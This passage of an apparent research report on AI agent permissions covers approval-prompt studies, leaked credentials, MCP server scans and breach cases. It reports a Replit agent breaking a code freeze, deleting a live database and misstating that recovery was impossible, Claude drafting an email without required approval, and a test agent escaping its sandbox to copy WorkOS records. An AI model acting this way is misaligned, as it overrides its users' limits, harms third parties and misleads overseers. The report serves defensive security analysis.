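| Stating a policy | The user can't state one | The user can write any rule, even a program |
| Turning it into the system's own rules | The system ignores the user's input | The user's rule applies exactly as written |
| Enforcing it | The system relies on the agent to comply | The user judges each action |

Twelve systems tried to reduce the user's effort, 11 gave policies a formal basis, and 12 enforced them without leaving the decision to a language model. No system did all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

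Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and Codex. These tended either to ask constantly or to let a model decide with little explanation. Claude once created an email draft without asking, although the user had set that permission to "Needs approval". They found no way within Claude Cowork to withdraw an earlier session's access to a folder. ChatGPT's agent mode offered no permission settings for its remote browser. These products change quickly, so the details may be out of date.

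### Approval rates and missed dangers

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), also from Anthropic, puts the figure at 97%. Anthropic also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these prompts, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node program, which in practice is almost the same as allowing everything.

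A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and two reviewers each approve 97%. The first could have refused all ten dangerous requests and 20 others she didn't want, while the second refused 30 harmless requests and approved every dangerous one.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. This suggests that people read plans. But a user may reject a plan because she prefers another approach, so the difference doesn't show how many dangerous commands users approve.

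To measure how often people catch bad requests, researchers have to include requests they know are bad. In a coding study for Anthropic, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused only 13.6% of these requests. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

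The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than employees protecting their company's files. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it used the study to justify replacing prompts with its own automated reviewer. Still, people missed about five in six dangerous commands even before they had seen many prompts, which suggests that fatigue is only part of the problem.

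People did better in an experiment that described actions in plain language. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people who did not work in software to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what its tasks required. The 34 participants who had to approve every action refused these seven about 60% of the time. They allowed a call to the airport 88% of the time, but a public post about the trip only 21%.

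The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of wording, but people can plausibly judge "post publicly that you are travelling" more accurately than a shell command. Approving one of Yan's extra actions also isn't necessarily a mistake. One was travel insurance for $12, and a user is entitled to decide she wants it after all.

### Predicting a person's choices

If a person's decisions are consistent, software might learn to make them for that person. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 people in the United States and excluded two for invalid responses. Participants imagined training a personal assistant and answered 20 questions about whether it could share particular data with particular tools. They could answer yes or no, permanently or just for that occasion. A quarter of the questions included data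 that the tool didn't need.

Participants overshared data more often than they undershared it. When they wrongly believed that a tool needed some data, they shared it about 78% of the time. Even when they recognised that the tool didn't need it, they shared it 38% of the time.

The prediction system gave a language model each person's earlier decisions, demographic details and attitudes to privacy, along with recommendations based on people who had made similar choices. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Always predicting that the person would share would have been correct for 69.3% of the 7,563 decisions in the data. Without any of a person's earlier decisions, the system was correct for 66.9%, slightly below that baseline. With decisions on one to four earlier queries, it was correct for 77.7%.

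The system wrongly granted access in 15.2% of the cases where the person had refused, and wrongly denied it in 14.8% of the cases where the person had agreed. A wrong denial may interrupt the task, while a wrong grant may disclose data that nobody can take back. Wrong denials were especially common for payment details, where the system denied 87.5% of the requests people would have allowed. The rate of wrong grants was highest for social apps, at 23.3%.

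A company could use only the system's high-confidence predictions and leave other requests to the user. This raised accuracy to 94.4%, but the system then decided only 25.9% of requests. Wu and colleagues tested it only on permanent answers, excluding those where people wanted the assistant to ask again, so it may do worse on decisions people find difficult. Even a perfect predictor would reproduce people's choices, including their tendency to share too much.

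### Ways to ask less often

The main alternatives to constant prompts each hand over some of the user's authority:

| Remedy | What the user decides | What the user hands over |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a plan once | Whether the steps suit the task | The agent fills in whatever the plan leaves open |
| Reuse an approval within limits | Which tools, recipients or amounts to allow | The agent can repeat the action unseen within those limits |
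| Ask only about costly or irreversible acts | Whether serious acts may proceed | Whoever classifies the acts decides which ones the user sees |
| Let a model decide routine cases | The cases the model refers to the user | The model interprets what the user's words permit |

Brigham and colleagues built six permission assistants and compared them in three scenarios. They found that user input could greatly improve security and privacy, and that AI help could reduce the effort, but no design was best in every scenario. The comparison used three simulated responders instead of real users, so it shows only how the designs perform under assumed behaviour.

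NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as a way to reduce the number of prompts. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans, but nobody has shown that they notice dangerous steps. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends keeping the original limits in force if the agent has to change its plan.

*Options, Not Clicks* tests software called ConLeash, which reuses an approval only within stated limits. Each of the 16 participants did three tasks with it and three with ordinary "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow" buttons, and 15 preferred ConLeash. The participants also wrote 48 limits in their own words, and the software failed to interpret three because wording such as "don't touch my photos" was too vague. The preference for ConLeash is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a count of the harmful actions each interface prevented.

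In Yan's experiment, standing rules blocked a smaller share of the actions that went beyond the agent's tasks than individual approval did. A group of 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. When the agent then asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond its tasks, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed each action individually. Overall, their rules and refusals blocked about 40% of these actions, compared with 60% in the other group.

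Yan can't say why people who had written rules approved more. They may have felt the rules already protected them, but the study didn't test this. Yan recruited some of this group after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar among those assigned at random.

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, propose a system that judges each action by how much harm it could do and whether anyone can undo it. The system refuses dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and asks a person about the rest. They haven't tested this on users. The classification is a weak point, as Yan found with a separate model that sorted tools by their names and descriptions. In a simulation of "never" rules, it missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed.

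The strongest evidence for letting a model decide comes from Anthropic's auto mode, which became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. It allows simple actions such as reading files, and a classifier reviews the riskier ones. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with 1,053 people. In an earlier test, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

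In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not authorised the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Similarly, the purchasing agent's reviewer could wrongly take "sort out the laptop order" as permission to exceed $1,500. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

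Asking users for approval less often may not make them more careful about the requests that remain. For a third group in Yan's study, a model handled eight routine actions and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the tasks. These users approved 46% of the seven, slightly more than people who were asked about all 18 actions. Eighteen prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue, so a longer study could find a benefit. For now, saving time is a stronger reason to use fewer prompts than improving decisions.

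### What a second approver adds

Anthropic's test is also informative about second approvers, because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands separately. Their totals imply these results:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Person refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 |

The classifier alone let through 116 dangerous commands. Requiring a person's approval as well would have stopped only six of them. A second approver who rarely notices danger adds little protection, even when the two checks are separate.

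Calculations for multi-party rules often assume a much lower miss rate. If two people each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and their errors were independent, requiring both to approve would stop about 25% of them. Shared mistakes would probably make the real figure lower.

The second person may also rely on the first instead of checking. In a hospital, a second nurse can double-check a dose by working it out from the prescription or by looking at the first nurse's answer and agreeing with it, but only the first method is independent. A manager who sees that a colleague has approved an order may assume that the colleague read it. Neither Anthropic nor Yan gave the same request to two people, so their studies can't show how often this happens with agents' requests.

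Anthropic's classifier did worse when it could read the agent's own messages and the results of its tool calls, so the company removed both. In Wu and colleagues' prediction system, the language model tended to follow recommendations based on similar users even when those recommendations were wrong. People might behave differently from these models, but the results are a reason to hide the first approver's decision and the agent's explanation from the second approver.

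For an expensive order, a company could show the second manager only the employee's original request and ask what item, quantity and maximum price they would expect. The software would then compare these answers with the order. To find out whether the second check is worth the delay, the company could plant orders with known faults and count how many the second manager catches that the first missed.

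## Measurements and surveys of agents in use

Evidence about how organisations control agents' access in practice comes from scans of public code for exposed secrets, counts of the servers that agents connect to, and surveys of staff. These sources show that long-lived keys are still common, but they include almost no data on multi-party approval or behaviour-dependent permissions.

### Secrets in agent skills

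Developers extend agents with skills, which are folders of written instructions and scripts for a particular kind of task. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills listed on SkillsMP, a public marketplace, on 12 February 2026. They searched the text and code for signs of credentials, ran 3,156 suspicious skills with fake keys, and reviewed by hand the ones that seemed to leak. They found that 520 skills (3.1%) exposed credentials, of which 83 were malicious and 437 contained developers' mistakes. If the sample is representative, the whole marketplace held about 5,200 such skills.

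The most common mistake, in 352 skills, was printing sensitive values such as tokens to the screen. Developers do this while testing and forget to remove the line. In an ordinary program the token might end up in a log, but agent software usually passes printed output to the language model, where an attacker could extract it with a planted instruction. A company whose own code never shows credentials to the model can therefore still expose them by installing somebody else's skill.

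Only 107 skills had a secret hardcoded in their files. Chen and colleagues describe 89.6% of the affected skills as exploitable, meaning that they leaked credentials while running. The tests used fake keys, so the figure doesn't show how many real keys worked. After the researchers reported the problem, developers fixed 91.6% of the cases involving hardcoded secrets. Some of the same secrets survived in more than 50 independent copies of the code, so deleting a secret from the original files does not help much unless the owner also revokes it.

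### Secrets in public code

GitGuardian, which sells secret-scanning software, ran the largest scan. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.65 million new secrets in code published on GitHub during 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Of these, 24,008 were in MCP configuration files, and 2,117 of those (8.8%) worked when the company tested them. The true number of working secrets may be higher, because the company cannot test many types of key.

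Setup instructions are partly responsible for credential leaks. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) found that the official MCP servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab took their credentials from command-line arguments or environment variables, which are often set in a configuration file. A developer who follows such instructions and then publishes the whole project also publishes the key.

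*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) warns that GitGuardian's totals are a vendor's measurement, not a census, because they depend on what its detectors recognise and how it removes duplicates. GitGuardian originally reported 23.8 million secrets for 2024, but has since improved its filtering of false alarms and reduced that figure to about 21 million. The increase in 2025 was 34% against the revised figure, but would have been 21% against the original.

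GitGuardian also retested secrets that had worked when it first found them. Of those from 2025, 77% still worked, as did 70% from 2024, 66% from 2023 and 64% from 2022. Owners seem to cancel a leaked secret fairly soon or not at all. Nearly 70% of the 2022 group still worked in January 2025 and just over 64% a year later, so about one in twelve of the remaining secrets stopped working that year. At that rate, it would take roughly eight more years for half of the rest to stop working.

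AI coding agents also publish secrets. In 2025, 3.2% of code changes that listed Claude Code as a co-author contained one, compared with 1.5% of all public changes. For much of the year, the Claude Code changes were about twice as long as changes people made alone, which may explain part of the difference. By December the rate had fallen to about the human level.

GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal code repositories it monitored and 5.6% of the public ones. The internal repositories belong to organisations that let GitGuardian scan their code, and these organisations may not be typical. Agents can also post secrets themselves. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) searched Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found 572 strings that looked like API keys in posts and comments by 101 agents. The researchers matched patterns and did not confirm that any of the keys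 worked.

### The origin of the 8.5% figure

Writers on agent security often repeat that only 8.5% of MCP servers use OAuth. The figure comes from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a study published on 15 October 2025 by Astrix, which sells credential management for agents. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) still cited it in November 2026.

Skverer collected the README files, or introductory documentation, of 5,205 projects on GitHub and had a language model classify the credentials each one mentioned. About 53% of the MCP servers used static API keys or access tokens, 8.5% used OAuth, and 26.4% mentioned credentials that the model couldn't classify. Without the unclassified servers, OAuth's share of those with credentials rises to about 14%. Roughly 30% of the projects turned out not to be real MCP servers, so the percentages are probably based on 3,600 to 3,800 servers.

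Nobody ran the servers for this study. A README may describe the key that a server uses to reach another service, such as a map provider, but not how an agent logs in to the server. Many of the projects run on the user's own computer, where an agent may not need to log in. The 8.5% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often the documentation of popular open-source projects mentioned OAuth in 2025, but not of how many servers are now protected by it.

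### Counts of live servers

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a better estimate for servers on the public internet. The team, led by Fudan University, used two search engines for internet-connected devices to find 28,715 candidates, contacted each one and confirmed 7,973 live servers. Of the live servers, 30.45% used OAuth, 29.00% used a static token or API key, and 40.55% let anyone use their tools without logging in.

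The rise from 8.5% to 30% does not show that OAuth use more than tripled, because the two studies counted different things. Two smaller studies of live servers produced very different results again:

| Study | Date | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skverer | Published October 2025 | Documentation of 5,205 projects | 8.5% use OAuth |
| Zhou and colleagues | Published May 2026 | 7,973 live remote servers | 30.45% use OAuth, 40.55% have no login |
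| Sohail | June 2025 | 76 reachable servers from two directories | 83% require a login |
| Padilla | July 2026 | 414 servers that accepted a test connection | 8.2% use OAuth |

*Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) reports a high share of servers requiring a login because most of its sample came from Smithery, a hosting company that puts its own login in front of its customers' servers. On Smithery, 53 of 56 servers required a login, compared with 10 of 20 elsewhere. The simplest explanation is that developers accept whatever the host sets up, although those who care about security may choose such a host. If developers do accept the host's setup, a few hosting companies could change the overall share faster than thousands of developers could. Relying on a few hosts also concentrates risk. GitGuardian found a flaw at Smithery that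 exposed more than 3,000 hosted servers.

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) reports that 91.8% of the servers tested lacked OAuth. However, the tests excluded servers that answered the first connection with an authentication error, and therefore many with a working login. More usefully, Padilla found in one scan that 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone use their tools without a credential. Three days later, 193 of the 464 had disappeared, so any such percentage also depends on the day of the scan.

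An older scan by the security company Knostic probably had a similar bias, because a search that identifies servers by their replies is most likely to find those that reply to anyone. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* reports that the scan found 1,862 servers and that all 119 checked by hand listed their tools without a login.

The number of servers is uncertain. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Censys, which sells internet-scanning data, started looking only on 24 April, so much of the increase may reflect a more complete search. About 90 of the servers in the April count offered tools with names such as `run_command`, though Censys suspects that some exposed servers are test systems or traps for attackers.

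A missing login matters only if the server exposes something worth protecting. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of servers without logins and found that most were tests or demonstrations. But one was a company's internal customer database, which let anyone read more than 5,000 records containing names, addresses and phone numbers.

OAuth does not guarantee a secure login either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found at least one flaw in each. The most common flaw, found in 114 of them, let anyone register as a client and choose where the server would send the one-time login code. An attacker could register a website, trick a user into approving the connection, and collect the code. These 119 were the servers that allowed automatic registration and that the researchers could test from start to finish, so this flaw may be less common among the other 2,309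 that used OAuth.

### Surveys of organisations

Surveys can cover private systems that outside scans cannot reach, but they rely on what staff know and are willing to report. In January 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and Oasis, which sells software for managing the identities of programs and agents, published a survey of 383 professionals. It found that 92% lacked confidence in older identity systems and 78% had no formal policy for creating or removing agent identities.

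With a random sample of 383, the margin of error would be about three percentage points for the first figure and four for the second. Self-selection adds more uncertainty than that, since people who are worried about agent identities have more reason to complete a survey about them.

The 78% is the more informative figure, because a respondent can check whether a policy exists. But a company may remove old agent accounts automatically without a formal policy, or have a policy that nobody follows. Lack of confidence is harder to interpret, because it can mean anything from mild doubt to a known failure. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14 of every 22 respondents with a policy also lacked confidence, so having a policy evidently did not reassure most of them.

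Gravitee, which sells software for managing APIs and agents, reports that 88% of organisations in its survey had confirmed or suspected security incidents involving agents. This doesn't contradict the other survey, which covered preparation rather than incidents. But Gravitee's figure combines confirmed and suspected incidents, so an unexplained alert may count the same as a stolen database.

The survey also counts organisations rather than agents. If every agent had a 1% chance of an incident in a year, independently of the others, a company with 210 agents would have an 88% chance of at least one. The survey results are therefore compatible with a low risk per agent. They also can't show whether companies with better controls had fewer incidents.

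The scans, server counts and surveys could all miss problems at the same company. Suppose the procurement company keeps a permanent API key in a private repository, runs its ordering server behind a firewall, and has a purchasing agent its security team doesn't know about. A scan of public code would miss the key, a count of public servers would miss the server, and a member of the security team could truthfully report no incidents in a survey.

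None of these studies measured requests, and counts of servers alone can also make security look worse than it is. If one server with OAuth handles 9,900 requests a day and nine forgotten demo servers without a login handle 100 between them, 90% of the servers are open but 99% of the requests go through OAuth.

### How many organisations use the three measures

Nobody appears to have published a count of agents that use time-limited secrets. The closest substitute is the share of servers with OAuth, but it is a poor one because each authorisation server sets how long its tokens last, so a token that works for a year would count the same as one that works for 15 minutes.

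Evidence about long-lived keys is better, though it is also indirect. Any secret that leaked in 2022 and still worked in January 2026 was not time-limited in any useful sense. Among customers of GitGuardian's identity-management product, 60.4% of the problems it flagged were secrets that had stayed in use too long. This is a share of the problems, not of all the customers' secrets. *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind*, from Okta, which sells identity software, reports that three in four plugins for Microsoft Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security teams, can use a long-lived API key. This figure shows what the plugins accept, not what customers chose.

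Behaviour-dependent permissions are harder to count from outside. A scanner can detect whether a server asks for a login, but not whether it would refuse to send an email because the agent had read confidential prices a minute earlier. The clearest sign of wide use is Claude Code's auto mode, which many people probably use because it is now the default on several plans. However, its use is weak evidence about agents that handle purchasing or payroll. Companies that run policy services could publish a better measure, such as the share of agents' requests that were decided partly on earlier actions.

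There is no comparable count for multi-party authorisation either. Amazon offers it for some backups, but that doesn't show how many customers have turned it on or whether any apply it to agents. Even approval by one person is far from universal, since many Claude Code users skip permission prompts. Researchers could ask survey respondents whether any of their agents can pay a supplier or delete live data with fewer than two approvals. Respondents could check the answer in their systems' settings, which they can't do for a question about how confident they feel.

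## Incidents involving stolen or excessive access

Scans and surveys rarely show what happens after a credential leaks. After a break-in, companies sometimes publish those details, including which credential the intruder used and how long it kept working. In all six cases below, the system accepted the credential or signature as valid, so a login check alone could not have stopped the damage.

### Salesloft Drift

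Drift is an AI chat product that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Many of these companies had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep sales and support records, and some had connected it to their email. They granted this access through OAuth, so Drift held tokens for hundreds of organisations' systems.

Salesloft, which owns Drift, hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate the theft of these tokens. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to the company's GitHub account from March to June 2025, downloaded code and looked for secrets. The intruder then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the customers' OAuth tokens.

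Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thefts from Salesforce ran from 8 August to at least 18 August. The thieves counted the records in each customer's account and exported them in bulk, including user lists and support cases. They then searched the exports for passwords and cloud keys. Revoking a Drift token would not cancel any secrets they found, so customers also had to search their own records for exposed secrets and replace them.

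Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* quotes a Google analyst who put the number of potentially affected organisations at over 700. RH-ISAC's *Salesloft Drift AI Abused for Further Attacks on Salesforce Environments* reports that the security companies Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks confirmed losing business contact details and support-case data. The software company Elastic found that one email account was exposed but that the thieves had not reached its Salesforce records.

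On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access tokens and refresh tokens. A refresh token is a longer-lived credential that software exchanges for new access tokens without asking the user again. The revocation came 12 days after the first known theft and two days after the last, so it probably protected little of the data. The thieves used the email tokens on 9 August, and Google revoked those only after confirming this use on 28 August.

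Salesloft could invalidate Drift's OAuth tokens centrally by replacing its own client keys, but customers who had connected Drift with API keys had to revoke those keys themselves with the services that had issued them.

Short-lived access tokens would have made little difference if the thieves could also renew them. Restricting the tokens to Drift's own network addresses would have been more useful. Drift's genuine traffic came from a published list of addresses, and Salesloft later told its partners to treat connections from anywhere else as suspect. The thieves connected from other addresses, sometimes through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, and the tokens still worked. However, an intruder inside Drift's cloud environment might have connected from an approved address. Proof of possession, which requires whoever uses a token to hold a matching private key, would have had a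 similar weakness if Drift had kept the keys in the same place as the tokens.

Although Drift is an AI product, the attackers did not need to manipulate its language model. A similar theft could happen at any company that stores tokens for its customers' systems.

### A deleted production database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything without his permission, but the agent ran a command that wiped the application's live database. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

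Replit's platform had given the agent its database access so that it could build the application, and this access covered live data as well as test data. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the records, but he tried anyway and succeeded. The backup, rather than access control, limited the damage.

Expiring tokens would not have helped, because the agent was in the middle of its work and needed only one command. A token that lasted 15 minutes, or even one minute, would still have been valid, and revocation would have come too late. Access to the live database could have been granted for a single deployment and withdrawn afterwards, but that would have helped mainly by keeping the live data out of the agent's scope the rest of the time.

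The freeze existed only as text in the model's input, like the purchasing agent's $1,500 limit. A simple behaviour-dependent permission, enforced by a policy check outside the model, could have blocked every change to the live database during the freeze, regardless of the model's stated reason.

Asking Lemkin to approve the command might also have prevented the deletion, but only if he had recognised what the command would do. In Anthropic's test, people refused fewer than one in seven clearly dangerous commands. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones, a safeguard that doesn't depend on anyone reading a prompt carefully. He also announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not make changes.

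When Lemkin asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had "panicked". Such a reply is more text from the model, so it is weak evidence of the cause. A log of the commands and the permissions that allowed them would be more useful to an investigator.

### Agents that search for secrets

In the Replit case an agent misused its own access, but attackers also use agents to find other people's credentials. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used the ARTEX toolset to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets. They used these secrets to take over the applications, then used agents to take further actions inside the affected organisations.

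ARTEX began as a tool for penetration testing, in which security specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. In *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months*, Zorz (2026) compares it with earlier testing tools that criminals adopted, such as Cobalt Strike, and notes that they adopted ARTEX much faster.

A program such as the nightly stock-checking agent presents an application secret to obtain a token in its own name. A thief who has the secret can keep doing the same until the secret expires, which can take months or years, or an administrator cancels it. It therefore makes little difference whether each token lasts 15 minutes or a day.

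The thief can do whatever the organisation has allowed the application to do in its tenant, the organisation's own area of a cloud service. If the application can read every employee's mailbox, the thief can too. No employee takes part in this kind of login, so nobody receives a phone prompt they could refuse.

Microsoft describes a pattern of attacks, so there is no single time to revocation. Each owner had to revoke the leaked secret before the attackers' agents found it, and GitGuardian's retests suggest that many owners take years to revoke leaked secrets, if they do so at all. With workload identity, developers would have no permanent secret to publish by mistake. Where a company still needs application secrets, early expiry dates would make many of the old ones in public code useless.

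### The OpenCode keys

OpenCode is an open-source coding agent. Its optional online service, Console, stores a team's API keys for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and uses them to call the models, so team members never see the keys. Like other custodians, Console has the drawback of holding many teams' keys in one place.

An intruder accessed one of OpenCode's older systems on the night of 16 October 2026, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026). The next morning, the company emailed the 1.4% of Console users whose keys might have been exposed and told them to cancel the keys with each provider. Co-founder Dax Raad said that keys stored on users' own machines were not affected.

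Anyone with a copy of one of these API keys could run up charges on the owner's account until the provider cancelled the key. Deleting a key from Console did not cancel it. A spending limit in Console did not cover requests that a thief sent straight to the provider, but a limit set at the provider would have.

OpenCode wrote only that keys "may have been exposed", but one user reported unauthorised charges of $281 at OpenAI and $168 at Anthropic, and another reported losing $1,700. Anthropic and Google blocked keys they believed were exposed, and refunds were under way within days, according to InternetUA's *Чергова діра в безпеці* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch's reporting.

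OpenCode issued its warning quickly, but it is unclear how long the thieves could use the keys. By 19 October the company had not announced when the unauthorised access began, and owners cancelled their keys at different times. A custodian that encrypted each team's keys separately, as in the design by Yu and colleagues, would have made stolen files less useful. OpenCode had not explained how the intruder got in, so we can't tell whether encryption would have been enough.

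### The WorkOS customer records

WorkOS sells login and access-control software to other companies. Its staff looked up customer accounts in an internal tool that combined sales records, support discussions and excerpts from customers' Slack conversations. In October 2026, an outside AI agent logged in to this tool and copied records in bulk.

Developers had meant to use the credential only while testing the tool on their own machines. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) explains that the live version of the tool also accepted it, and that it was predictable enough for the agent to log in. The tool should not have been reachable from the internet, and it had no limit on the number of requests. WorkOS had moved most of its internal tools to a platform with stronger protections, but not this one.

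The agent first gained access on 25 October and retrieved records in bulk on 30 October. WorkOS discovered the intrusion only after the retrieval had ended, when an employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system. The company closed public access to the tool that day and had replaced or revoked the credentials for connected services by the end of 31 October.

The copied data included names, phone numbers, sales histories and summaries of conversations. WorkOS's first public account, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), reported no evidence that the intruder had reached its customers' login systems. It warned that fraudsters could use details from past conversations to make false requests look real.

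That first account, published on 2 November, also discussed the rise of attacks by AI agents. A security researcher then contacted WorkOS and accepted responsibility. The researcher had been using ARTEX to test an agent's hacking ability when the agent escaped its isolated environment and reached WorkOS by accident. An independent forensics firm compared the researcher's evidence with WorkOS's logs and confirmed the researcher's explanation.

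Controls therefore failed both at WorkOS, which exposed its tool, and in the researcher's test environment, which let the agent contact a system outside the test. A network rule limiting the agent to a short list of machines would have protected WorkOS and every other third party. The researcher confirmed that they had deleted the data and shared it with nobody, but revoking the agent's access could not have ensured this.

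### Three signatures at Bybit

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025 is a clear example of multi-party authorisation failing even though every signature was valid. It did not involve an AI agent. Bybit kept a large amount of ether, a digital currency, in a wallet whose transfers needed approval from several people. Each signed with a private key on a separate hardware device. The keys had no expiry date, and together they could authorise any transaction from the wallet.

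The signers prepared and viewed transfers in a web application from a company called Safe. Safe later reported that attackers had taken over a developer's laptop on 4 February and used the developer's active sessions to enter Safe's cloud account. The sessions required a fresh login every 12 hours, but the attackers could use each new session the developer opened. On 19 February they changed the application's code so it would behave differently for Bybit.

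Two days later, three signers saw what looked like a routine transfer to another of Bybit's wallets. The transaction they signed replaced the program that controlled the wallet, which let the attackers empty it. They took about 400,000 ether, worth roughly $1.5 billion. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Nobody could reverse the transfers, because transfers on a public blockchain are final within minutes.

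Nobody had stolen the signers' keys or forged a signature, and the rule requiring several people to sign worked as designed. The signers lacked an accurate and independent display of what they were signing. Their hardware devices received the true transaction but showed it in a technical form that was hard to interpret. Because all the signers relied on the same web application, a fourth signer would probably have seen the same false transfer.

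A separate program could have decoded the transaction and refused anything except a transfer to an approved address. Unlike the signers, it would not have depended on the altered web page. An organisation that lets an AI agent prepare payments needs a similar check.

### The cases against the three measures

The judgements in the following table were made in hindsight, on the assumption that each organisation had set up the measure competently and applied it to the system that failed.

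| Case | Behaviour-dependent permissions | Time-limited secrets | Multi-party authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | Would have limited it, by refusing bulk exports | Would have limited it, if renewal needed a key stored elsewhere | Would have limited it, if bulk exports needed approval |
| Replit database | Would have prevented it, by enforcing the freeze | Would not have helped | Would have prevented it, if an approver had understood the command |
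| Application secrets (Microsoft) | Would have limited it, by refusing unusual actions | Would have prevented it wherever the secret had expired before anyone found it | Would have limited it, for high-impact changes |
| OpenCode | Would have limited it, through a spending cap at the provider | Would have limited it | Would not have helped |
| WorkOS | Would have limited it, by cutting off rapid requests | Would not have helped | Would not have helped |
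| Bybit | Would have prevented it, by refusing a change to the wallet's program | Would not have helped | Was in use and failed |

The WorkOS entry for time-limited secrets is debatable. If the testing credential had expired before the tool went live, the agent could not have used it. But the main fault was that the agent could predict the credential, and a developer replacing it might have chosen another predictable one. Tokens from an authorisation server would have prevented the login because they are hard to guess, however long they last.

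Approval is marked differently for Drift and WorkOS because the data was taken in different ways. The Drift thieves ran large export queries, which a company could single out for approval. At WorkOS, the agent made many rapid requests to a tool that staff used for routine lookups, and no company would ask two people to approve each lookup. OpenCode's customers could not have approved each call to a model either.

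Behaviour-dependent permissions do best in the table partly because the category is broad, covering a freeze, a spending cap and a rule about wallet programs. Someone would still have had to think of the right one beforehand. With similar foresight, a company could have avoided two of these incidents without any of the three measures, by separating its test and live databases or taking an internal tool off the internet.

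### Reading case reports

Published cases make access controls seem to fail more often than they do. Companies usually have to tell customers when their data is lost, but they have little reason to announce that a policy check refused a bad request or that a stolen token expired before anyone could use it.

The AI company Perplexity published an account of a near miss. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) describes an agent that spent two weeks in October and November 2026 looking for the company's cloud credentials. At one point it sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. Whenever it reached one account's request limit, it switched to another, using more than 40 in all. It failed to obtain any secrets or private customer data.

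The hindsight judgements above assume that attackers would have behaved the same way if the extra control had existed. This case weakens that assumption, because the agent adapted to the controls it met. No single account showed the full extent of its activity, so a permission based on each account's own history would have missed much of it. A spending cap or request limit at OpenCode or WorkOS might have led the intruder to work more slowly or split the requests.

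Perplexity's own agent product flagged the activity, so the company had a commercial reason to publicise it. Investigators also found evidence of attacks on two other companies, where the attacker did obtain cloud credentials. The Hacker News reports that nobody has disclosed those companies' names, so the public knows less about the more damaging attacks.

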